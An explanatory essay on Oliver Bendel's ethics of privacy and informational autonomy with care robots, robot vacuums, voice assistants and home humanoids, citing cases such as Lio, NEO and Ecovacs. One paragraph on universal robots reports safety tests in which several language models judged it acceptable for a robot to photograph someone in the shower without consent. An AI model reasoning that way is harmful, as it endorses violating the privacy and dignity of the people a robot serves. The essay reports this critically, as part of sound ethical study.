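# Oliver Bendel on privacy and surveillance by service robots, social robots and voice assistants

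## Who Oliver Bendel is and what "informational autonomy" means

Oliver Bendel is a philosopher and information systems scholar in Switzerland who writes on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence. Some of this work concerns surveillance by machines that help people in homes, hospitals and nursing homes. A robot that fetches medicine or chats with a resident needs cameras and microphones to find its way and pick up commands, but these can also record the person it serves. Bendel made this point in articles from 2017 and 2018. His main term for what people stand to lose is informational autonomy, which is roughly a person's ability to inspect, correct, delete and make decisions about the data on them, and to understand what others do with it.

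Bendel was born in Ulm in 1968 and studied philosophy, German philology and information science at the University of Konstanz. According to the biographical page *Scientist*, he earned a doctorate at St. Gallen with a thesis on humanlike software agents and early social robots. He became a professor at the School of Business FHNW (the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland) in April 2009, and FHNW lists him at its Institute for Information Systems. He has spoken as an expert in the German Bundestag and the European Parliament. About 250 of his more than 600 publications are encyclopedia articles, which may explain why so much of his work depends on definitions.

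### Information ethics and machine ethics

Bendel works mainly in information ethics and machine ethics, and both bear on spying robots. Information ethics is the study of how people behave, and how they should behave, when they offer and use information technology. Applied to robots, it covers what the machines do to people's data. Machine ethics is concerned with whether one can build a machine that follows moral rules, and so whether a robot could behave better. In the foreword to his lexicon *300 Keywords Informationsethik* (2016), Bendel calls information ethics essentially a discipline of reflection and machine ethics one of design. He writes that a head is enough for information ethics, while machine ethics requires picking up the screwdriver at some point. In the keynote *KI und Robotik* (2018), however, he described machine ethics as a discipline of both reflection and design.

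*Service Robots in Public Spaces*, an article Bendel wrote for the online magazine Telepolis in 2017, illustrates this division with small delivery robots. They are about half a metre high and travel on the pavement, where their cameras may film passers-by from below. From the perspective of information ethics, the problem is that the robot captures features of people who never ordered a parcel and have no obvious way to see the images. A remedy from machine ethics is to program the robot not to record faces or certain parts of the body, or at least not to evaluate them. This remedy has limits for security robots, which are meant to supply personal data when, for example, somebody steals a handbag. Bendel therefore suggests encrypting their recordings and letting only authorised people decrypt them. He grants that the word "morality" is controversial when applied to machines. That dispute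 matters little for privacy, because whether a filter protects passers-by doesn't depend on what it is called.

His method also differs between the fields. According to the announcement *Oliver Bendel Joins the University of Potsdam as Visiting Scholar* (2026), in information ethics he first establishes what a system consists of, which data it processes and what effects it has, and only then asks whether that is acceptable. In machine ethics he builds prototypes, including chatbots, voice assistants and household robots, to find out whether a given moral rule can work in a machine. His writing on robots and privacy belongs mostly to information ethics and relies on published descriptions of the devices. It can therefore establish what a robot is equipped to do, but not whether a particular robot in a nursing home ever sent a recording to anyone.

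### Service robots, social robots, care robots and voice assistants

A service robot performs services for people outside industrial production, such as cleaning, carrying, guarding, informing or caring. A care robot, which Bendel also calls a "nursing robot" in English, is a service robot that supports or replaces human carers. His main English text on these machines is *The Spy who Loved and Nursed Me* (2018), also published in Telepolis. His examples there include Care-O-bot 4, which fetches and removes things, and Robear, a heavy bear-shaped machine that helps a carer lift patients.

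A robot is social because of its relation to living beings, whatever its job. In a chapter for a Swiss technology assessment study, *Grundlagen zu sozialen Robotern und zu Emotionen und Empathie*, Bendel and Jeanne Kreis define a social robot as a machine with sensors and moving parts whose purpose is to bring about certain thoughts, feelings and actions in a person by imitating a living being. Bendel's more recent definition, in *That Robot Suits You Well!* (2025), has five dimensions: interaction with living beings, communication with them, proximity to them, representation of some of their features and, at the centre, benefit for them. The older definition is more useful for thinking about privacy because it makes the effect on the person part of the machine's purpose, and people may well tell more to a device they have come to treat as company.

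A voice assistant, such as Siri or Alexa, is software that takes spoken commands and answers aloud. It may run on a loudspeaker, a phone or a robot. Bendel compares voice assistants with what he calls assistant robots, which are generalists that inform, guide and entertain. He sees the body as the difference, because people carry Siri in their pockets but it does not move through a room by itself.

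These classes overlap, and Pepper, a child-sized robot made by SoftBank, falls into several. In a 2017 article, Bendel puts it among entertainment and toy robots. He notes that SoftBank markets it as able to detect and show emotions, and adds that it has none. A year later it appears as an assistant robot and a companion in Japanese households. It is a social robot by either definition above. In a nursing home, where it informs and entertains residents, it does part of what Bendel expects of a care robot, although he does not list it as one. It also converses, as a voice assistant does. One of the *Abstracts* on his website describes Pepper quizzing diabetic children in hospital on the carbohydrates in their food.

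Pepper's hardware stays the same in all these roles. It has four microphones, two high-definition cameras, a distance sensor and a wireless connection, with software to recognise faces and analyse expressions, gestures and voices. In *Themes and Research Directions in Privacy-Sensitive Robotics* (2018), which came out of a workshop of roboticists, social scientists and lawyers, Rueben, Aroyo and colleagues class Pepper with the robots that need an outside computer, usually in the cloud, to function. Bendel is right to start from a robot's equipment rather than its class, because a buyer cannot tell from the label "entertainment robot" how much personal data the robot can gather, and a "care robot" may gather very little.

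### Informational autonomy

Bendel has defined informational autonomy more than once, in different words. In the 2017 article it is the possibility "to access information by oneself", to look at one's own personal data and, where necessary, to adapt them. The 2018 article gives a fuller definition, in which a person with informational autonomy can decide whether personal data are created and who receives them, and can view them, change them or have them deleted. The concept also means that users should understand how others collect, process and interpret their data, and be able to act on that understanding.

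The change matters for robots because the longer wording extends a person's control to the moment before the camera switches on and to the deletion of the data. Under the shorter wording, control begins only once the data exist, since a person can only inspect and adapt what somebody has already stored. The demand for understanding is the hardest to meet. Bendel holds that algorithms a layperson can hardly follow already threaten informational autonomy, whatever happens to the data afterwards. Informational autonomy is best treated as a matter of degree, because he offers the items on his list as examples, without saying which are necessary or how much understanding is enough. On a strict reading, nearly everyone who owns a networked device would fall short.

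Bendel cites Rainer Kuhlen for the concept. According to Orbicom, Kuhlen was professor of information science from 1980 to 2010 at Konstanz, where Bendel took his degree in that subject. The subtitle of Kuhlen's 2007 essay on Google, *Macht Google autonom?*, includes the phrase "ambivalence of informational autonomy". His lecture *Ohne offenes Wissen keine informationelle Selbstbestimmung* ("Without open knowledge, no informational self-determination") shows where the idea comes from and how much broader it was.

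Kuhlen starts from informational self-determination, a right that the German Constitutional Court recognised in its ruling on the 1983 census. The right lets individuals decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of their personal data. The court reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them may lose the freedom to plan and decide for themselves. It also held that nobody has absolute control over "their" data, and that the state may restrict the right by law where the general interest outweighs it. Kuhlen considers this right rather defensive and wants to add active rights to read, write, communicate and share knowledge. He places the resulting autonomy in the tradition of Kant's call to use one's own understanding.

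This background explains the odd first part of Bendel's 2017 wording, since accessing information by oneself has much more to do with Kuhlen's right to read than with data protection. By 2018, Bendel defines informational autonomy as control over personal data and only remarks that it is related to freedom of access to information. The narrower definition is adequate for discussing robots that watch people.

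### Privacy, self-determination and personal autonomy

Informational autonomy is closest to informational self-determination, a related concept that Bendel says is "also a legal term". A person can go to court over a violation of informational self-determination, whereas informational autonomy is an ethical standard, which Bendel regards as reaching beyond the law. A device may therefore comply with every statute and still leave its owner with little informational autonomy.

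Privacy is a broader concept than informational autonomy, and scholars have argued over its definition since the late nineteenth century. Rueben and colleagues describe several competing definitions. One defines privacy as control over access to oneself and to information about oneself, and another as freedom from the public gaze. A third, contextual integrity, ties privacy to the norms for sharing information in a given setting, so a patient may properly tell a nurse something that may not properly reach an insurer. They also report a division of privacy into informational, physical (over one's space), psychological (over thoughts and values) and social (over dealings with others and their influence). Informational autonomy overlaps chiefly with informational privacy. Bendel says that the two concepts meet where there is a data subject and a data problem.

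Personal autonomy, by contrast, is the ability to act and live without depending on other people. The entry on augmented reality in Bendel's lexicon shows why he separates the two. Glasses that display data around passers-by may violate the passers-by's informational autonomy, but the same technology can help a disabled wearer get about. The gain and the loss affect different people in this case, whereas a care robot can increase a person's personal autonomy while reducing that same person's informational autonomy. Bendel's argument about care is based on this possibility.

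If a robot rolls into a bedroom at night but records nothing, there is no data to view, correct or delete, so informational autonomy seems untouched. The robot still intrudes on privacy, however. Bendel writes that a robot "penetrates physically into the privacy", occupies space and takes up attention, none of which requires a recording. Informational autonomy may also be affected, because the person in the bed usually cannot check that the camera is off. If this autonomy includes understanding what a device does with data, not knowing reduces it even when the device does nothing. A visible shutter over the lens would restore some of that autonomy without changing what data the robot collects.

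Suppose a robot records with its owner's consent and sends the recordings to the cloud, where copies spread over several servers. Bendel warns in the 2018 article that people then have little chance of finding their data, and so of deleting them. If privacy is control over access, the recording itself is unobjectionable, because the owner agreed to it. The owner may even have gained personal autonomy, if the connection also brings help in an emergency. But the owner has lost most of their informational autonomy, since consent satisfies only the first item on Bendel's list. Informational self-determination is also at risk, because the right recognised by the Constitutional Court covers the use of data as well as their disclosure.

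The case is harder if the owner knew beforehand that the data would be irretrievable and agreed anyway. Bendel does not settle whether that person exercised informational autonomy or gave it up. He insists that others respect a patient's decision to donate data to research, and he proposes the patient declaration as a document for recording such wishes in advance. This suggests that an informed decision can outweigh a later loss of control. That reasoning would be far less attractive if the person had only ticked a consent box while setting up a vacuum cleaner.

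### Calo's three concerns

Bendel's articles also cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, whose chapter "Robots and Privacy" divides the effects of robots into direct surveillance, increased access and social meaning. In a summary carried by the Lifeboat Foundation, Calo explains that direct surveillance grows because robots can go where people cannot and detect what people cannot see. Access increases because a robot opens a new way into the home. An attacker who hacks it may obtain video and sound from inside, and a government with the proper legal process may reach it through the internet. Social meaning arises because people respond to humanlike machines as though somebody were there. A robot can therefore interrupt solitude, and the record of how its owner treats it may contain the kind of material a psychotherapist would want.

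Informational autonomy covers direct surveillance almost entirely, since surveillance produces data about people who did not decide on it and often do not know of it. It also covers increased access, and Bendel warns about networked robots with both the operator's servers and outside attackers in mind. Social meaning involves both revealing records and lost solitude. Bendel's concept applies to the records, which are personal data of a more intimate kind, but not to lost solitude, which even a robot with no memory or connection could cause.

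Calo had developed the point about solitude in an earlier article, *People Can Be So Fake*, because scholarship had treated privacy and technology as a question of information. Coggins makes the same criticism of robot ethics in *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots*, using the hypothetical case of a companion robot in a household to argue that the field recognises only informational harms and overlooks people's occasional need to withdraw from company. The objection succeeds against the concept of informational autonomy but only partly against Bendel, because he also writes about privacy in the wider sense. He counts a robot's claim on attention as an intrusion and worries about machines that follow people from room to room. However, he does not examine how the constant presence of a simulated companion affects someone.

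How much this omission matters depends on whether people keep reacting to a robot as if it were a person. Calo relies on many studies in which people reacted this way to humanlike technology, and on reports of soldiers who risked their lives to save a robot. These make the reaction credible, but the summary contains no evidence that it lasts after a year of living with a machine. If it wears off, lost solitude is a problem only in the first weeks, but if it lasts, a resident who shares a room with Pepper could have full control over every recording and still never feel alone.

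## Care robots: more independence, less control over personal data

Bendel's argument about care robots goes back to *Der Spion im eigenen Haus* ("The spy in one's own house", 2014), which compares the data that different medical robots gather. A surgical robot works on a patient for only one operation. It may record bleeding, the state of the organs and the patient's reactions, but conventional operations produce such data too, and doctors need some of them for aftercare. Therapy and care robots often stay with a person for a long time. With the right sensors, some intelligence and a good memory, Bendel wrote, they would gradually become all-knowing, uncanny companions. They could register what their owner does and feels all day and whether an illness is getting worse. They could also pick up what the rest of the household says, cooks, watches on television and looks up online, although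 those people may never have wanted a robot.

Bendel expected such robots to pass their data to manufacturers, IT companies, health insurers and the police. Doctors and carers might have good reason to receive some of it, but in his view even a doctor should not know everything about a patient. He gave no example of a robot that had done any of this. He conceded that most robots in health care at the time were by no means "Datensauger" (data vacuums), but said they could easily become so. The article is therefore a forecast, and its list of recipients is based on who might want the data. Five years later, Bendel (2019) made the same kind of argument in *Pflegeroboter aus ethischer Sicht*, writing that insurers would surely like to use data from care robots. That is plausible, but it does not show that insurers have any way of getting the data.

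### Cameras, networking and mobility

Bendel's 2018 Telepolis article is easier to check because he sorts the risks by four technical capabilities: cameras, microphones, networking and mobility. Each is useful in care. Microphones, for example, pick up commands but also private conversations, a problem care robots share with every voice assistant.

Cameras help a robot move safely and recognise the right people and objects. Staff may also look through them to check on a patient, which Bendel accepts if they "knock" virtually first. But somebody, authorised or not, might switch the camera on while the patient is undressed, which violates privacy even if nobody stores the picture. Face recognition affects informational autonomy too, because software that matches a patient to the right medicine can also estimate age and gender and, in principle, draw conclusions about health and mood. Bendel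 worries particularly about mood, because people drop their public mask at home, and a sick person may feel hatred or sadness that they would rather hide. He even calls the mere presence of such cameras an invasion of privacy. That is too strong for somebody who asked for the robot, though it fits a nursing home resident who had no say.

Networking connects a robot to cloud services, databases and people who can help in an emergency. Its main drawback is that it reduces informational autonomy, because of the untraceable copies already mentioned. Attackers can also use the connection to plant malware that makes the robot collect more data.

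Mobility allows a robot to fetch things, but also to intrude on people's space by following them or suddenly coming towards them. If the robot is recording, it can film in every room it can enter rather than just one. Bendel sees shutting the door as the only defence, and not every patient can do that.

The privacy risk of each capability depends on what it is combined with. Paro, a robotic seal for people with dementia, has sensors for light, temperature and sound, and it stays where somebody puts it. It keeps a small record of how people treat it and how often they stroke it, but it cannot recognise a face. Care-O-bot 4 has cameras with face and gesture recognition, microphones, a network connection and wheels. It could in principle identify who is in a bedroom and send that information elsewhere.

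In a chapter in *Pflegeroboter*, Bendel (2018) wrote that care robots can usually gather more data than therapy robots because they are often more mobile and have more sensors. He also noted that most care robots were prototypes, found mainly in test environments and at trade fairs, whereas therapy robots were in practical use worldwide. Care-O-bot 4 had largely moved to shopping centres, without its arms and under the name Paul. Few patients had therefore encountered the robots that best fitted his warning.

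### The conflict between two kinds of autonomy

Bendel's articles contain an argument that one can set out in four steps, although he does not number them:

1. A robot must sense its surroundings in order to fetch, carry or recognise people.
2. The same sensors can reveal who a person is, how they feel and how ill they are.
3. A frail person cannot easily leave the room, shut the door, or find and delete the data.
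4. The robot therefore increases the person's autonomy in daily life and reduces their informational autonomy.

A man who cannot get out of bed has to ring for a nurse and wait if he wants a glass of water. With a robot, Bendel points out, he can send for things again and again without wearing out a nurse or a relative, and he may be able to stay in his own home for longer. But the robot has to find both the glass and him, so its camera captures him in whatever state he is in. Unlike a healthy person, he cannot walk out or close the door when he wants to be alone, and the robot can come to him whenever its software or its operator sends it. If the pictures of him leave the building, he would also have to find out from his bed who holds them.

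Bendel calls this a mismatch between the robot's mobility and the patient's. It is the best part of the argument, because the people who gain most from a mobile robot are also the least able to get away from it. They face this problem even if their data never leak.

The gain in personal autonomy is less certain than step 4 suggests. Bendel warns that human carers may visit less often as robots improve, and that providing a personal robot for every patient depends on cost. A robot shared by a whole ward may be in use elsewhere when the man wants his water.

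### How much data does help require?

Mannheim, Edan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on step 1 in *Balancing personalization and privacy*, for which they interviewed 18 researchers and developers who work on assistive social robots for older people. The interviewees named 41 types of data that such robots use, including video, facial recognition, sleep, eating and time spent with family. One company director insisted that a robot without facial recognition cannot be a social robot. The interviewees were describing their own products, some rather defensively, so the interviews are better evidence of what data developers think they need than of what data the robots send.

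A robot can sense its user without storing personal data, however. The same director said that his company's robots recognise faces and speech on board, and that the company tries hard not to store private data on them. Mannheim and colleagues classify robots by whether they store personal data and whether they go online. A robot that does neither poses little risk to privacy, but it cannot recognise its user at the next session. A robot that stores data but stays offline can adapt to a person, and privacy then depends on who has access to the machine. A robot that goes online without storing data can hold richer conversations within a single session. A robot that does both can offer the most but also raises the most serious privacy concerns.

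By this classification, a robot needs sensors but no biographical data to bring a patient a glass of water, whereas it needs stored data to ask after the patient's grandchildren by name. Bendel writes that cameras support safety and health but lead to the loss of informational autonomy. He concludes this too quickly, because the camera only makes the loss possible. Whether it happens depends on what the robot stores, where it sends the data and who can see them.

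Patients' control over their data also depends on the choices they are given. Mannheim and colleagues found that developers treated consent as "all or nothing", so older people had to accept a robot's entire data policy or do without the robot. One product manager said that his company's robot had no setting for turning off individual functions and that some people covered the camera, which a bedridden person could not do.

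Another interviewee described a group of older people who at first refused to let any data leave the robot. They changed their minds once they could decide which data went to whom, for instance to their own doctor. This is a second-hand anecdote from someone who works for a company, but it shows that the two kinds of autonomy need not conflict, since people who decide who receives their data may get more help without giving up control.

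### Human carers also watch

Nurses already see patients undressed, notice when they are sad and write notes that colleagues read, so a care robot would add little harm through observation alone and might even be a relief. In the *Pflegeroboter* chapter, Bendel cites early findings that robots can reduce patients' shame during intimate washing. He adds that the shame may grow if patients believe the robot understands what it sees, or realise that people could be watching through its cameras.

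The second of these worries concerns the real difference between robots and human carers. A patient can see when a nurse is in the room, and the nurse cannot replay the scene to others afterwards. With a robot, someone the patient cannot see may be watching through the camera, and many people may watch a recording. The comparison with human carers therefore weakens Bendel's objection to cameras as such, but not his objection to recording and hidden viewing. Bendel also expects care robots in the narrower sense to work mostly alongside carers, so both would usually observe the patient.

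### Lio as a test case

Lio, a padded robot arm on a wheeled platform made by the Swiss company F&P Robotics, is a better test of the argument than Care-O-bot 4 because it has worked in real care homes and clinics. In the Telepolis article, Bendel wrongly counts it among the robots that "cannot leave their place". He wrote in 2019 that Lio rolls around by itself, and *Co-Robots as Care Robots* (Bendel, Gasser and Siebenmann, 2020) describes a platform with four wheels and autonomous navigation. Lio already had wheels when a technician steered it around two Swiss homes during a study for a thesis completed in 2017. In one rehabilitation clinic it covered about 42 kilometres a month, according to *Lio* (Mišeikis, Caroni and colleagues, 2020), a paper by the manufacturer's staff.

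The correction helps Bendel's case, because Lio has all four capabilities and can also open doors. To remind residents of an appointment, it knocks, opens the door, makes its announcement and closes the door again. A shut door, the only defence Bendel saw against a mobile robot, does not stop it. Lio needs a marker near the door handle, and its map can include no-go areas, but a resident cannot arrange either from bed.

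There is some evidence that Lio increases personal autonomy. For several weeks it helped a woman with paraplegia at home by picking up bottles, opening them and handing them to her. She steered it with her smartphone for harder tasks such as taking off her jacket. This is a single case reported by the manufacturer's staff, but it is the kind of gain that Bendel describes. The gain isn't automatic. Users answer Lio's questions by pressing its head, and in a usability study with eight participants, one person could not reach the head while sitting down. Having to stand up was uncomfortable, and that person eventually broke off the interaction.

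Lio's design answers part of Bendel's privacy objection. Its on-board computers process all visual and navigation data, and its map of the building comes from laser scanners, which do not photograph anybody. If Lio stores face data, it encodes them so that nobody can recover the original images. Only speech goes to outside companies, under a data protection contract, so Lio did not listen constantly. Lio thus shows that a robot can use images without sending them to a cloud. In their abstract, Mišeikis and colleagues go further and write that Lio has no need to send "any sensitive data to cloud services". This is hard to reconcile with the speech processing, since what a patient says can be as sensitive as a picture. They also call the stored face data anonymised, although face recognition works only if the data still single out a person.

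On-board processing also does not prevent people from watching patients. Nursing staff can use a web browser to view live camera feeds, patient data and a log of Lio's actions, and to steer the robot remotely. A carer could therefore look into a bedroom even if no image reaches a cloud server. The developers describe access levels for their technical software and a light strip that shows where Lio is heading, but they do not mention any signal to patients that somebody has opened a feed.

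Bendel and colleagues report that patients were informed about the camera and that those responsible handled the data with care. They add that nobody can rule out future abuse, and that for safety reasons hardly any door may stay closed in rooms that people share with robots. They describe no case of misuse, so their account does not support the idea that Lio spied on anyone. It is only weak evidence that no misuse occurred, however, because two of the three authors worked for F&P Robotics and the studies they draw on, with 18 and eight participants, dealt with speech, touch and appearance rather than data flows. They also distinguish between possible and actual surveillance in factories, where they say that robots could monitor workers but that they know of no case in which the cameras were used to do so.

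More recent care robots divide data processing between the device and external servers, much as Lio did in 2020. According to United Robotics Group's *Humanoid and social robots in care*, the company's robot uMe analyses camera images on the device and sends spoken dialogue to an external AI service, though customers can switch the dialogue off. heise online's *Soon 100 social robots from Navel Robotics in use* reports the makers' statement that the social robot Navel generally stores data locally and uses European servers for part of its AI. Both accounts come from the manufacturers, not from audits.

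Lio also fulfilled part of the 2014 forecast. The robot did stay for a long time, as FHV's *Robots in elderly care* (2023) records a 22-month evaluation in the living areas of two care facilities. As of 2020, however, it was not the all-knowing companion in the forecast, because it could only match keywords in speech and did not approach people on its own initiative. Its developers planned for Lio to find particular people and, after handing someone a glass of water, to check that the person had drunk it.

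Such a check could prevent dehydration, but on-board processing would protect privacy much less here than when Lio only fetches the glass. A robot can deliver water without telling anyone what it saw. If it finds the glass still full, that information helps only if the robot acts on it, which means telling a carer that the resident hasn't drunk if a reminder fails.

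## Robot vacuums, voice assistants and companion robots at home

The patients who tried out Lio were at least told about its camera. Private buyers have to learn about a robot's sensors from an app and a privacy policy, and their visitors may learn nothing. Home robots are usually vacuum cleaners. *Robot vacuum*, a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), counts these machines among the first robots to become widespread in everyday life.

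### Maps, pictures and cleaning logs

In his 2018 keynote, Bendel discussed the JISIWEI i3, a Chinese robot vacuum with a surveillance camera, motion detection and Wi-Fi, which sends a live picture of the home to its owner's phone. He asked what happens to the information about flats and houses that such machines collect and pass on, and whether a vacuum should be able to exclude the residents from its surveillance. He left both questions open, having said at the start that questions and remarks would be enough for this talk.

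A robot vacuum's floor map shows the size and layout of a home. According to *What your robot vacuum knows about you*, a guide from the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE, 11 of the 12 models in one of its reviews make such maps. The number of bedrooms suggests how many people live there and perhaps how well off they are, even though the map contains no faces. The map also stays accurate for years, so an old copy is nearly as useful as a new one. In an article reposted in Pam's (2024) *Robot Vacuums That Collect Photos, Videos And Audio Of Users*, the technology site Techdirt recalls warning in 2017 that iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, might sell this kind of data. The article does not report a sale.

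A camera image can show who is at home, what they are wearing and which medicines are on the table. Robot vacuums mostly use cameras to avoid obstacles, and some makers claim that their models recognise more than 100 objects.

A robot vacuum's cleaning log records when it ran, where it went and which parts of the floor it missed. A single entry is trivial, but a few months of entries show when the home is usually empty if the owners run the vacuum while they are at work. Many of the vacuums' apps also record location.

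Arlec and Roborock told CHOICE that their robot vacuums keep maps on the device, whereas other companies send them to a server, especially if the owner wants to see the map in the app. BSI points out that a vacuum can run offline, in which case it transmits nothing but loses functions such as phone control. CHOICE's tester says that models without mapping may clean at random and miss large areas.

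Like users of care robots, owners of robot vacuums give up control over their data in exchange for help. But most of them could sweep the floor themselves, so a manufacturer needs a better reason for each sensor it adds than it would for a care robot. Owners who can't sweep are in a position closer to that of people who use care robots.

The privacy policy of Ecovacs, a Chinese vacuum maker, partly answers Bendel's other question, about excluding residents. According to the policy, the devices blur any part of an image where they detect a human body, to "eliminate the possibility" of identifying a person. This works only if the software recognises the body, and a letter lying on the floor may still show a name. Privacy is harder to protect when the vacuum doubles as a security camera, because its owner wants to see burglars but presumably not relatives coming out of the shower. The vacuum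 then has to tell residents from strangers, which probably requires face data on the residents it should ignore. Blurring everybody avoids the need for face data but makes the vacuum a much poorer security camera.

### What microphones pick up

A microphone can still record people who move out of a camera's view. In his Telepolis article, Bendel notes that assistants such as Alexa can pick up distant or very quiet sounds, and he divides the information in a recording into content, diction and voice. Content, or what somebody says, can give an operator facts about the person's life, opinions and ideology. Diction, or how they say it, may indicate their education, social skills and state of mind. The voice can identify the speaker, and software can also use it to estimate age, gender, health and emotion.

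Suppose a woman tells her smart speaker to cancel a dinner because her hip hurts. Her words reveal a health problem and a change of plan, her phrasing may suggest how educated she is, and her voice may suggest that she is sad. She could have left out the hip and, with some effort, phrased the request differently, but she had to use her voice to speak. If the operator has made a voice profile from the recording, deleting the transcript does not delete the profile. Letting her delete past commands therefore restores only part of her informational autonomy.

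Bendel writes that one can obtain "total information" by such means. He gives no error rates for the software, though, and an inference from a voice may be wrong. A false record that somebody is depressed can also do harm, but that person needs a right to correct the record more than they need secrecy. Bendel does not oppose every use of emotion recognition. The keynote presents BESTBOT, a chatbot prototype from 2018 that uses it to notice users' problems more reliably, although he calls the result an immoral machine inside a moral one.

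People who never chose a voice assistant may also talk to one, for example when a waiter answers a call from Google Duplex. Duplex, another example in the keynote, calls ordinary telephones to book tables and appointments for people who have chosen to use it. Bendel asks whether it should pass on data about the user and about the person it is talking to.

### Do people who feel overheard talk differently?

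Bendel writes that people under constant pressure from listening devices lower their voices, leave out details, stop belching, and avoid punch lines, private language and words of endearment. Eventually they may avoid some conversations altogether, because they know that no exchange stays hidden. If he is right, a device can do damage without recording anything, because people change their behaviour when they believe it may be listening, and deleting any recordings would not undo that damage.

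He cites no study for this, and he is writing about people in health care, who may be ill and unable to leave. The claim is also in tension with the worry that people confide in humanlike machines. People who forget the microphone talk freely and lose control of their data, while those who remember it protect their data but feel less at ease at home. Both can happen in one household, but they are unlikely to happen to the same person in the same conversation.

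*The Robot Privacy Paradox* (Lutz and Tamó-Larrieux, 2020) provides some evidence on what people worry about. In June 2016 the researchers paid US residents on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk two dollars each to answer a questionnaire about social robots, and analysed 480 responses. Respondents were 34 on average, and most had no experience with such robots, so the researchers showed them pictures first.

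On a scale from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very high concern), respondents worried most about what manufacturers and other institutions would do with their data, with an average of 3.72. The average was 3.17 for misuse by other individuals, such as hackers and stalkers, and only 2.22 for physical intrusion by the robot. Among the physical intrusion items, respondents worried least about a robot asking personal questions (1.90). Lutz and Tamó-Larrieux caution that some items described much more drastic events than others, which makes the averages hard to compare. The low score for physical intrusion is also weak evidence of how Bendel's bedridden patient would feel, since the patient, unlike a healthy 34-year-old, cannot get up and close the door.

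The researchers then tested whether worried people were less willing to use a robot. None of the types of concern had a significant effect on intention to use one, but expected benefits and the attitudes of friends and family did. The researchers call this a privacy paradox, which is a rather strong term given that respondents were imagining a robot from photographs. In the model for overall concern, worried respondents also expected fewer benefits, so worry may still affect intention indirectly.

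The survey neither supports nor refutes the claim that people change how they talk, because it measured intentions, not behaviour. Somebody may want a robot and still whisper near it. An earlier interview study about Snackbot, a social robot in a workplace, is more of a problem for Bendel. According to Lutz and Tamó-Larrieux's summary, most participants could not grasp what kinds of data the robot collected and did not expect it to sense people behind it. People have little reason to lower their voices near a robot that they believe cannot hear them. If this ignorance is common, the self-censorship Bendel describes will be found mainly among people who understand the technology, which is awkward for a concept that treats understanding as part of autonomy. A proper test would compare how the same household talks with the device on and with it unplugged.

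### Companion, wearable and universal robots

A companion robot is designed for conversation, so it gives people more reason to talk than a loudspeaker does. Xi and Oehlberg (2026) describe companions such as ElliQ as always on, always "listening", and storing health data, intimate moments and confidences. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, consider social robots a bigger threat to privacy than ordinary smart home devices, partly because they have humanlike features and can act on their surroundings. The Swiss report *Soziale Roboter, Empathie und Emotionen*, to which Bendel contributed, cites the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn in stating that robots with cameras and microphones are potential spies and so make privacy at home impossible. Both this claim and Bendel's remark that cameras deprive people of their informational autonomy treat a possible loss as certain.

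In 2025 Bendel turned to robots small enough to wear. *Oliver Bendel on Wearable Social Robots* records a conference talk he gave while wearing one of them, AIBI, around his neck. These devices can play games, provide information, describe the surroundings and help with loneliness. In the abstract of *Wearable social robots for the disabled and impaired*, Bendel (2026) lists privacy and intimacy among the risks, and having care and information anywhere and at any time as a benefit. In another summary on his *Abstracts* page, he writes that such robots become part of the wearer and extend the wearer's senses.

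A robot worn on a necklace is both useful and risky because it is always available. It goes with its wearer to the doctor, into the bedroom and into a friend's kitchen, while a robot vacuum stays in one home. Many wearers can get away from the robot by taking it off, which a bedridden patient cannot do with a care robot. The friend, however, cannot take it off the wearer. A robot that describes the room can help a blind wearer, but, like augmented-reality glasses, it necessarily describes the other people there too.

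Bendel points out that wearable robots of the 2020s can work without an internet connection, so they need not send any of this to a company. The problem is also small for now, since *About Wearable Social Robots* describes the market as relatively small and the early models as having teething problems.

Bendel has also recently written about universal robots, general-purpose machines for the mass market that use large language models to communicate, perceive and control their movements. He expects them to arrive in the foreseeable future and to cause individual, social and ecological problems. A robot that understands whole conversations would be much closer than Lio to the all-knowing companion he predicted in 2014.

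Such a robot would also need the judgement to refuse some orders. Lindahl (2025) reports safety tests in which several language models rated it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to photograph somebody in the shower without consent. The models were answering test questions, and no robot took such a picture. Their answers suggest that Bendel's machine ethics is needed here, because a general-purpose robot can have good reasons to enter the bathroom.

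NEO, a humanoid by the Norwegian-US company 1X, is an early attempt at a robot for all household chores. Sandoval (2026), in *What The Rise Of Home Humanoid Robots Means For Privacy*, gives its height as 168 centimetres and its price as 20,000 dollars. When NEO cannot manage a task, a human operator can take over remotely and see into the home through its cameras, so the service includes the kind of hidden viewer Bendel feared in the sickroom. In early 2026, 1X announced an update that should reduce this human involvement, according to Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries*. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company's assurance that it uses data from household tasks to improve NEO, does not profile customers or sell data, and lets customers opt out.

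OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, states that nobody had reported any harm from NEO. This is weak reassurance, because 1X had only just begun to take orders. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* puts the first planned deliveries to private customers in the United States at the end of 2026.

### Who has watched people at home

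Robot vacuums have a longer record of privacy cases. The cases below come from journalists, consumer advocates and a court, and Bendel does not use them as examples in his articles.

Manufacturers have collected pictures from inside homes. In 2020, workers who labelled images for iRobot shared intimate ones online, including pictures of people on the toilet, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited by CHOICE. iRobot replied that the pictures came from development models and that the people in those homes knew about the video. They had agreed to be recorded, but hardly to have strangers post the pictures. The case supports Bendel's warning that people lose track of copies, although it involved test households rather than ordinary customers.

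*Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, repeats an Australian news report that Ecovacs vacuums were "surreptitiously" taking photos and recording sound to train the company's AI. CHOICE describes a more open procedure, in which the vacuum photographs an object it does not recognise and asks the user for permission to share the picture. If the company's software cannot identify the object either, employees of affiliates in China look at the picture. The two accounts may concern different data.

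Consent means less if people cannot find the controls, and *Saugroboter von Ecovacs als Spion in der Wohnung*, from the German outlet Netzpolitik, calls the relevant settings well hidden. Schneier on Security reports that Ecovacs's own privacy policy allowed the company to keep and use recordings, photos and videos that users had deleted in the app. Even without a break-in, this directly contradicts the item on deletion in Bendel's definition of informational autonomy.

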